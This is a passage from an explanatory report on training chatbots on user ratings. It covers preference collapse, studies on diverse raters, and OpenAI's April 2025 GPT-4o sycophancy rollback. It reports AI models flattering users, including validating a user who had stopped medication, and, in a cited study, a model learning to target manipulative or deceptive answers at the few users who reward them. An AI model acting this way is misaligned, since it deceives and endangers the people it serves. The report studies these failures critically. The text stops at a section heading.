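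The airline and retail changes are small enough to be noise. The telecom result is more convincing because scores fell in all six true-outcome runs across the two model sizes. But Kongsilp had no runs without training on this benchmark and none with evenly balanced lessons, so the imbalance may not have caused the drop.

Earlier work on self-training makes this explanation more plausible. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found that models such as Llama2-7B collected fewer and fewer correct solutions to hard problems over successive rounds. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) reports the same trend in models that also process images. Selecting a model's successes for training favours what it already does well, which can narrow its skills even if every training example is correct.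 Kongsilp did not measure whether repeated answers to the same request also became more alike.

### What might carry over to larger models

These are one author's experiments with very small models, simulated users and simplified versions of published methods, which might do better in their original form. Kongsilp also designed the WebShop shopper and built the stricter reader after seeing the previous one fail, and included a near-copy of the loafers message in its labelling guide. The shopping results therefore don't show how well that reader would handle unfamiliar users. Because the tasks had right and wrong outcomes, the experiments cannot show whether nightly training reinforces users' beliefs.

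The problem of hidden outcomes is the most likely to carry over, because it depends on what the user can see, and the results with larger models support this. Models may also continue to misread polite dissatisfaction to some extent. Qwen3-32B, which labelled the training data, wrote politely unhappy reactions itself and then mistook about half of them for approval. Current models are probably better at this, but Kongsilp did not test them.

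One bad lesson is much less likely to ruin a large commercial model. Cursor, for example, trains on large batches of interactions and tests each new version before releasing it. Kongsilp's system used every new adapter the next morning, however badly it did on the test. Restoring the previous night's adapter after a sudden drop in the score would have prevented the worst collapses. A private model on someone's phone would be more exposed, with only one person's feedback and perhaps no reliable test.

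The experiments here did not test whether larger models would also get worse over months of judging themselves, or when lessons are scarce. There is some evidence that long-term learning from users can work. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), a model improved from real people's implicit feedback over a long deployment, though on a narrow task designed for the experiment. Larger models can also use reliable feedback without any training. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) stored lessons from verified corrections as text for Claude Sonnet 5 to look up, and the model's success rate on banking tasks rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. But the model attempted each task only four times, and the corrections came from the benchmark's answer key, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

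## Collecting preferences from many people to widen the range of answers

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users prefer answers in style A and 40% prefer style B, and the starting model uses each style half the time. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. Training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model then gives

final odds of A = starting odds of A × (0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

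The trained model uses A 60% of the time when β is 1 and about 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

Asking more people does not change this. A developer who asks a million people instead of a hundred will measure the 60% support for A more accurately, but with β at 0.1 the model will still use A 98% of the time. Recruiting people who had been left out can change which style is more common. If support for A drops to 45% as a result, the model will use B about 88% of the time. That is fairer to the majority, but most answers are still in one style.

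Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". With no penalty, a 51% majority is enough for the best-scoring model to give the majority's answer every time. They also show that the starting model's biases persist after training. With a β of 1, the model in the example would end up using A 86% of the time if it had started at 80%, but only 27% if it had started at 20%, even though most users prefer A.

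### Raters can choose only from what they see

A reward model can learn a preference only if raters see answers that differ in the relevant way. Someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss may want a reply that mentions their faith. If the chatbot writes such a reply 4% of the time, a set of four answers includes at least one only 15% of the time. A religious rater will usually have to pick the best of four secular replies, and the data will not show that they wanted something else.

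Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at Meta in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers prepared the other three, usually a balanced answer and one for each end of a scale of values. The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" (individual autonomy).

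People's choices averaged close to the middle, but in every country many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models. In English, almost all of the models' average scores were on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models.

That figure probably overstates how much more people vary than models. Each person's score came from roughly seven choices per scale, so even people with identical values would have got different scores by chance. Each model's score was an average over all the prompts, which removes much of that noise. But chance cannot explain why every model was on the same side of the average person.

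When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included an answer with traditional values 15% of the time and one with survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, did not reliably help. Having the model write all four answers at once, with an instruction that they should represent diverse values, raised the two figures to 60% and 53%. The researchers call this "negatively correlated sampling" because one kind of answer in the set makes a second of the same kind less likely.

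The researchers also tested whether models learn more from varied sets of answers. GPT-4o picked the answer in each pair that better matched a target value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained two Llama models on its choices. With ordinary answers, even ones from 21 different models, the trained models expressed the target value better than the originals only about half the time. With varied answers from a single model, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also graded the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from consistent choices but not how it would respond to people's ratings.

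It also doesn't show that the trained models gave more varied answers. Each training run aimed at a single value, so a model could learn to always sound traditional, or always secular, without its answers becoming more varied. Varied candidates let a developer find out that 40% of people want style B, but if the developer then pools everyone's choices into one reward with a small β, the model will still rarely use that style.

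The researchers used their method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how opinions differ on a single prompt. Most earlier datasets don't allow this because only one person judged each set of answers.

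### A shared taste for familiar text

Raters who disagree about religion or politics may still have some tastes in common. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and predictable, and that this "typicality bias" makes models' answers more alike. They cite psychological research suggesting that people like things more after seeing them often, and that text that is easy to read feels more truthful. Their model of a rating is

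reward = true quality + α × log(probability of the answer under the starting model)

where α measures the strength of the bias. To estimate it, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators had rated correctness and helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness rating. Annotators tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities.

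With this reward, training raises each answer's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the starting model produces the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. Without typicality bias, training would not change those shares. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the power is 6.7, and the trained model produces the first joke 94% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the researchers estimated α from average probabilities per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

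The estimate may also include some real differences in quality. If two answers are equally correct, the clearer or better organised one may also be more predictable, and annotators would then be right to rate it as more helpful. But even if only part of α is bias, recruiting more people will not average that part out, because most of them share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise concludes that the problem persists as preference data grows. It also found that some models started out too varied, and that training a model to imitate examples could either increase or reduce diversity, moving it towards the right level.

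The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. In creative writing, this made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, and the paper reports no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The probabilities may not be necessary, however. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with asking for many answers without probabilities. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, adding the probabilities lowered GPT-4o's coverage score from 92.8% to 87.2% and raised Llama 8B's from 92.4% to 93.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, which lets the model avoid repeating itself.

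### Personal and pooled training compared

A single reward for everyone can hide minority preferences, so a developer could instead learn what each person likes. That requires knowing who gave each rating, which many datasets don't record. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links ratings to profiles of 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated answers from 21 models. With data like this, researchers can tell whether a 60–40 split in preferences comes from two groups with stable tastes or from people who choose almost at random.

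In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited the participants back about two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. The researchers had trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the PRISM ratings. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other used the same ratings but also learned ten "soft tokens" for each person, which are sets of numbers placed before the prompt to represent that person's tastes. Participants talked to both versions, the original Llama, and a Llama model whose prompt included a written description of the participant, without knowing which was which.

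| | Share of trials in which people preferred its first answer | Average rating compared with the original Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | baseline |
| Written description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Participants found the answers better after the model was trained on ratings, but about three quarters of the gain came without personalisation. Personalised training added only 1.5 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues had thought that pooling contradictory preferences from around the world might make the model worse for each individual, but they found no sign of this.

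The gap may be small because people mostly want the same things from an answer. It may also be small because the typical PRISM participant had made only about 19 comparisons, which is very little data for learning someone's tastes. A pooled model can also learn some differences from the prompts. If people who ask about prayer tend to like one kind of answer and people who ask about tax another, the model can satisfy both groups without any information about who is asking. The small gap therefore doesn't show that personal training would add little with more data.

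Some of the shared preferences were not good for a model to learn. People tended to choose longer answers, and the trained models' first answers were about 16% longer than the original model's. Participants also gave higher ratings to conversations in which the model was more sycophantic or acted more like a friend. On 1-to-10 scales graded by GPT-5.4, the trained models scored 0.50 higher on the first trait and 0.63 higher on the second. Participants rewarded specific, concrete answers even more, and the trained models scored 0.46 higher on this. Feedback from a diverse group can therefore make a model both more useful and more flattering.

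The researchers did not measure whether the models' answers became more alike. The trained models took clear positions slightly less often, but a small change in how often they did so is weak evidence about the range of their answers.

Simulated people are a poor substitute for varied raters, because a developer could simulate thousands of them and add very little variety. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographics and statements about their values. Given the person's actual conversations, GPT-4o picked their favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its writing for different people varied much less than the people's own writing. It tended towards subjects such as universal basic income and remote work, whereas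 people also brought up abortion and immigration.

### Training on the ratings of one group

A developer who has too little data about each person could train a model for each group. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. They trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on ratings from different groups.

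Each group's tastes carried over to the models trained on its ratings. Models trained on women's ratings wrote less toxic answers than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberals' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives'. The differences were small, however. Toxicity scores differed by 0.035 between the models trained on women's and men's ratings, while training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no training.

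People within a group also disagreed a lot. On toxicity, agreement within every group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A single reward for all women or all conservatives would hide many of the same disagreements as a reward for everyone. A system that uses group rewards also has to know or guess each user's group, and a wrong guess gives the user an answer based on a stereotype.

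Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement about the same answer:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| The average rating | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

The paper concludes that disagreement is useful information rather than noise. The comparison between the average and the majority supports this best, because both give one label per answer and the average did better. The average partly reflects the views of a minority who found an answer very toxic, which a majority vote discards. The poor result for full agreement is harder to interpret because raters agreed completely on only about 15% of answers, which left that model with much less data to learn from.

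Keeping the disagreement made the models better at meeting a single standard, low toxicity. The tests could not show whether it also made their answers more varied, because the researchers set each model to always give its most likely answer.

Few experiments with participants measure both quality and diversity after training on their ratings. Kirk and colleagues and Ali and colleagues measured only quality. More generally, *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) finds that most evaluations test only one of the two. Some brainstorming experiments measure diversity, but in these experiments people direct the model instead of rating it. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that a model's product ideas became more diverse when it worked on problems that people had chosen. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants' ideas became less diverse when the model led the conversation,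 and also in one of the two versions in which the participant led. These results suggest that people can widen the range of ideas by setting the direction, but they don't show what happens when a developer trains a model on people's ratings.

### What the remedies cost

The example with styles A and B shows what each remedy would do for users. The table assumes that everyone asks one question and that the personal system correctly identifies the preferred style of 80% of users.

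| Method | Share of answers in style A | Users who get the style they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward, β = 0.1 | 98% | 60% |
| Sampling in proportion to preferences | 60% | 52% |
| Personal reward, right for 80% of users | 56% | 80% |
| Both styles in every answer | – | 100%, but everyone reads twice as much |

Sampling in proportion to preferences makes answers more varied but satisfies fewer people than always using style A, because the model chooses at random and often gives style B to people who like A. Proportional sampling makes more sense when someone needs the whole range of answers, for example to simulate a survey or see which views exist. It also makes sense when the same person asks repeatedly and would be bored by the same story.

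Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across answers, so that the model gives answers in proportion to preferences. In theory, the model then matches a 60–40 split in preferences exactly, regardless of its behavior before training. The bonus would also encourage nonsense if it applied to every possible string of text, so the version they tested counts only answers that resemble natural language. This version reduced the mismatch between the model's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for OPT-1.3B. Both models are old and small, and the test measured agreement with a reward model rather than with people. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that few papers have tried to match a model's answers to the distribution of human values.

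Asking a finished model to vary its answers in set proportions does not work well. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which every option should have been equally likely, and more than 94% of calls gave the same option. For some prompts, the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the alternative, and no available temperature setting could make them equally likely. But the models can describe the right proportions, so a developer could have the model output them and use ordinary software to pick an option at random in those proportions.

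Personal rewards satisfy the most people if the system knows their tastes. If it were right about fewer than 60% of users, giving everyone style A would satisfy more of them. Personal rewards also make answers differ between users without giving any one user more variety. They remove a protection that pooling provides, because a person who wants to hear that vaccines are dangerous has little effect on a pooled reward but complete control over a personal one. A developer can limit this risk by personalising style while using the same safety and accuracy rewards for everyone.

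Showing both styles avoids having to guess, and on disputed questions it can be the fairest choice. But it makes answers longer and becomes impractical when there are twenty reasonable views instead of two. A developer also has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include.

Varied candidates can be used alongside these methods, since the methods all depend on knowing what people would choose. The drawback is that raters spend time on answers that most people would reject. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can fail if they eventually select one acceptable answer as the target. Other methods reward variety directly, without using data on who prefers what. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that favour rare but high-quality answers in the training data or give extra reward for novelty and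 surprise. These could help a novelist who wants an unusual plot, but they would not ensure that the answers included what religious users, for instance, had been missing.

### When only one answer is right

The main objection to widening the range of answers is that variety can be harmful when a question has a correct answer. If 30% of raters believe a false claim about a medicine, a model that matched the raters' preferences would repeat it 30% of the time. Preference collapse would be an improvement in such cases if the majority was right, and checking the claim against evidence would be better still.

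Separating questions into facts and tastes is not enough, because a single question can call for both agreement and variety. A maths problem may have one answer but several proofs, and trying different approaches makes it more likely that at least one attempt succeeds. A question about abortion law involves both facts and values, and answers need to agree only on the facts. It is sensible to apply shared standards to the parts of an answer that can be wrong and allow variety in the rest. Ratings alone cannot do this, because a thumbs-down for a false claim looks the same as one for an unwelcome opinion.

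### Who gives feedback and what they can say

Kirk, Ali and the Meta researchers chose and paid their participants, whereas users of a product decide for themselves whether to give feedback. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had given feedback. More than three quarters were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Many respondents came from AI forums and a paid survey site, so these figures can't show how people who give feedback differ from other users. Among the respondents, daily users were more likely to use the thumbs buttons, and those who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments.

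About 76% had used the thumbs buttons, but only 29% had written a comment. Commenters mostly wanted to improve the system's performance or report a problem. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the motives listed, even though OpenAI had asked for feedback about harm when it launched ChatGPT. About a third of the 78 people who had not used any of the feedback features had not known they could.

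Product design also affects what people report. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, a study done partly in collaboration with eBay, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 40 popular products with AI features and found no feedback tool in eight. The others almost always asked for negative feedback but asked for praise less often or in less detail. Many forms listed categories of problems to choose from. These lists always covered answer quality, such as accuracy, but only sometimes bias, harm or offensive content. Some products accepted feedback on the web but not on a phone, which leaves out anyone who uses only the phone version.

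The researchers also watched 13 eBay users try a new feedback tool. When the imagined problem was serious, such as a harmful answer, some people ignored the thumbs buttons and looked for a way to report it, because they thought the thumbs were only for voting. A reward based on thumbs would miss some of the most serious complaints. Participants liked a list of common problems alongside a text box. This format would also help a developer distinguish a factual error from an unwelcome opinion.

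Most feedback tools collect each person's feedback separately. Cooper and Zafiroglu point out that ChatGPT's users could not see other people's feedback, discuss it with them, or change their own after learning something new. A user who gave a thumbs-down to an answer about disability, and later heard from disabled people who found it helpful, could not withdraw the rating. Some users discussed ChatGPT on Reddit and other sites, outside the feedback system.

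Cooper and Zafiroglu suggest letting groups of users discuss what a model should do, and point to experiments with public input by OpenAI and Anthropic. Discussion can show things a vote would not, such as why 40% of people dislike style A and whether a different answer would suit everyone. But it takes much more time than pressing a button, and the people with time to take part may be no more representative than those who press it. It also may not produce more varied answers. A group that agrees on one rule for everyone could make answers more uniform, while one that accepts its disagreements could ask for several views to appear. Cooper and Zafiroglu also doubt that discussing a model's answers is enough, because the company still decides what the model is for.

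## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up ratings and flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI began using ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training GPT-4o, then the chatbot's default model. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI thinks the ratings were probably part of the cause, along with other changes in the same update. The company had released the update partly because users in a trial liked it.

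### The update and the rollback

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to quickly limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users, with paying users to follow, as Fortune reported.

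Some of the flattery was merely silly. When a user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Other answers could do harm. OpenAI found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. In one example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." People share such examples because they are shocking, and OpenAI has not said how common such answers were.

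Flattering answers reinforce whatever the user already believes. Their effect on diversity is harder to guess, because two people with opposite opinions would each get enthusiastic agreement, in answers with different content but a similar tone. OpenAI published no measurements of either effect.

### How the ratings could have tipped the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals. They cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. What the model learns depends on the relative weights of these signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed ChatGPT's memory, and included fresher training data.

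In its "early assessment", the company said that each of these changes had looked beneficial on its own but "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

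This is plausible because OpenAI often tests small changes separately before combining them. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, and the main reward gives the candid answer a lead of 1. Three changes to training each take 0.4 off that lead. With the drift penalty β at 0.1, the trained model would behave like this:

| Changes included | Candid answer's lead in reward | Share of candid answers |
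|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | over 99.9% |
| One | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| Two | 0.2 | 88% |
| All three | −0.2 | 12% |

The numbers are invented, and a memory feature would not act exactly like a reward. Still, the example shows how three changes could each pass when tested separately but together produce a very flattering model.

OpenAI has not published how it weighted its reward signals, or any experiment that isolates the effect of thumbs ratings. Some accounts are more definite than the public evidence allows. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI teams examined the update and found the "culprit" to be too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

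The new thumbs signal can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy, because the previous version was sycophantic too. OpenAI internally called the April update HH and the late-March version before it GG. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. OpenAI still rolled back to GG because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

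GG's flattery may have come from another kind of user feedback. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT users chose between two answers shown side by side, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on their choices. Employees called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization", according to a Wall Street Journal report that Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where people compare models' answers. Engineers kept using the comparisons for later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

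The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system prompt that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by rewriting the prompt, but that doesn't show the old prompt caused it, because a new instruction can suppress behavior the model learned in training.

The wider problem continued after the rollback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was public for only a few days, so most of these cases probably had little to do with that version in particular. Case reports also cannot show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

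### How the update passed OpenAI's tests

OpenAI's engineers had built many versions of the update. The handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety went into an A/B test with a small number of users. A version called HH did best, four employees told the Times. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, had generally looked good too. But none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, even though avoiding it was already a rule in the Model Spec. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

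The A/B test could not fill this gap, because it measured success by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. OpenAI had just trained HH to get better thumbs ratings, so a good result on them was to be expected and gave the company little information about whether the answers were true or good for users.

Choosing the version of a model that users like best can increase flattery even if nobody trains on ratings. Suppose a company compares five versions, and the correlation between flattery and popularity is 0.5. If both follow a normal distribution, the most popular of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in popularity and 0.58 above it in flattery. A company that repeats this selection with every update, each time starting from the version it last chose, could end up with a very flattering model.

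Rare harms are also hard to see in an average rating. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If the new model made things worse for all of them, the average rating would hardly change, and some of them might have liked its answers best.

Return visits have a similar weakness. By April 2025, the ChatGPT team, led by Nick Turley, had come to treat the share of people who came back daily or weekly as an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Times that returning shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". That must often be true, but people may also come back because a chatbot flatters them. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including a month-long study of 981 people, found the worst mental and social outcomes among those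 who used ChatGPT most. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may use chatbots more. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat extra visits as proof of a better model.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, did notice the problem. It tried HH in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check" and said that it felt off. A member of the team told the Times that the model was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate people with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's own account is milder. The company says that some testers found the model slightly off, that others were more concerned about tone and style, and that sycophancy was not explicitly part of the hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI gave good numbers from users more weight than its testers' unease,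 a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

### Ratings, their weight, or the decision to launch

If user ratings are simply a bad target, OpenAI should stop training on them. People in the trial liked HH, after all, and earlier training on side-by-side choices had made GPT-4o more popular without making it much better at science or reasoning. In the Journal report that Low reposted, one person who worked on the model described copying users' preferences and then using the copy to "max out the score".

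But OpenAI says, reasonably, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A company that ignored these ratings would miss many mistakes its users had noticed. Users also got HH withdrawn by complaining publicly that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and OpenAI recognised the problem within two days. The trouble may therefore lie more in one-click ratings than in users' opinions, since a thumbs-up doesn't show whether an answer was useful or just pleasant.

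OpenAI says the ratings were useful but had too much influence. Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used them, according to Georgetown Law. Meta's training on heart reactions fits this explanation, because giving hearts a small weight reduced helpfulness only a little and a larger weight reduced it more. This explanation is also the most convenient one for OpenAI, which can keep using the ratings if it gives them less weight.

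Georgetown Law puts much of the blame on the launch. In its brief, it points out that OpenAI released the update despite its testers' concerns, and cites a Financial Times report from earlier that month that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. This is the best documented part of the case, since OpenAI admits that it overruled the testers and had no sycophancy test. But a bad launch decision doesn't explain why training produced such a flattering model, and blocking HH would have left people with GG, which was also sycophantic.

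OpenAI could settle much of this by retraining the update with every combination of the three main changes, which would take eight models, and by trying several weights for the thumbs signal. Experts could then grade the answers for accuracy and flattery without knowing which model wrote them. If flattery rose at every weight and accuracy never improved, ratings would look like a bad target. If a small weight improved accuracy without adding flattery, OpenAI had given a useful signal too much weight. If the models trained without thumbs ratings were just as sycophantic, the cause was something else.

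To judge the launch decision, outsiders would need records of earlier launches showing how often testers objected to an update, how often the company overruled them, and how often the testers turned out to be right. If testers raise concerns about almost every update, overruling them in April was less reckless than it now looks.

Users approved of HH in a trial, but it was still unfit to release. That is evidence against using user approval to decide whether to launch a model. The case against using thumbs ratings as a reward is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much the thumbs signal changed the model.

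### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and sometimes offer an early version to users who want to give feedback.

OpenAI also promised in its first statement to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Whether this helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. HH did well on daily return visits as well as on ratings, so a company that judged satisfaction by return visits could easily have chosen HH again.

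The clearest documented change came with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common in the fast version's answers than in GPT-4o's, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

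Drops this large are probably real, but OpenAI was measuring something it had trained the model to reduce. If it used the same kind of grader for training and measurement, any flattery the grader missed in training would also be missing from the results. There is some outside evidence of improvement on a related problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues. GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

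OpenAI next added tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. It introduced them with an October 2025 update to GPT-5, and with GPT-5.1 it described them as part of its standard safety review before release. A later version of the test uses long conversations with simulated users who try to provoke bad answers. In the March 2026 system card for GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI reports that 99.2% of that model's messages in the test complied with company policy, compared with 94.5% for GPT-5.1 Instant. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable. The test is not a substitute for a sycophancy test, because a model could do well on it and still praise a terrible business plan.

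OpenAI reports that compliance with the Model Spec as a whole, which covers much more than flattery, also rose, from 72% for GPT-4o to 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. Some of the rise is expected, because OpenAI has changed the rules since it trained the older models.

Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or had them independently verified. In a follow-up that November, Georgetown Law (2025) proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure to reduce the risks of sycophancy.

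### Complaints that GPT-5 was too cold

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". Many people found it cold, and Platformer reported a backlash against the launch and the sudden removal of the older models. One user told Altman that the upgrade had "killed off" a friend. OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

The complaints don't show that most people wanted the flattery back, because those who had grown attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to write. A model can also be warm without agreeing with the user. For example, it can be kind to someone who has stopped taking their medication and still tell them to call their doctor.

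Even so, the complaints came when OpenAI was worried about growth. In October 2025, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", and cited the top of LM Arena as an example of where the company should be. The Journal report in Low adds that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals and could now benefit from them. The signals had greatly increased the number of daily users, according to the company's internal figures.

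In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann took the memo to mean that user feedback would replace checks by human professionals. OpenAI denies this. It told the Journal that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted its training to stop user signals from becoming too powerful.

OpenAI still learns from its users. GPT-5 came with a router, a system that chooses which model answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains it on how often people prefer an answer, when they switch models, and measured correctness. The company also considered how much users liked GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, according to Fortune (2026). Users of these models can choose a friendlier style and adjust the warmth and enthusiasm, which at least lets people have a warmer chatbot without changing the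 tone for everyone else.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite pleas from a small group of devoted users. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, some users say ChatGPT is as sycophantic as ever with the newer models, but the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed how much weight thumbs ratings now have in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether that weight has fallen since April 2025.

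## Simulated users who reward harmful or false answers

OpenAI has not shown how much thumbs ratings contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. Researchers can isolate the effect of ratings in a simulation, because they decide who gives the ratings and what those users like. In the main experiment of this kind, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users who liked certain harmful or false answers. The model learned to give such answers within a few rounds. When only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to give them to those users and behaved well with everyone else.

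### The training loop

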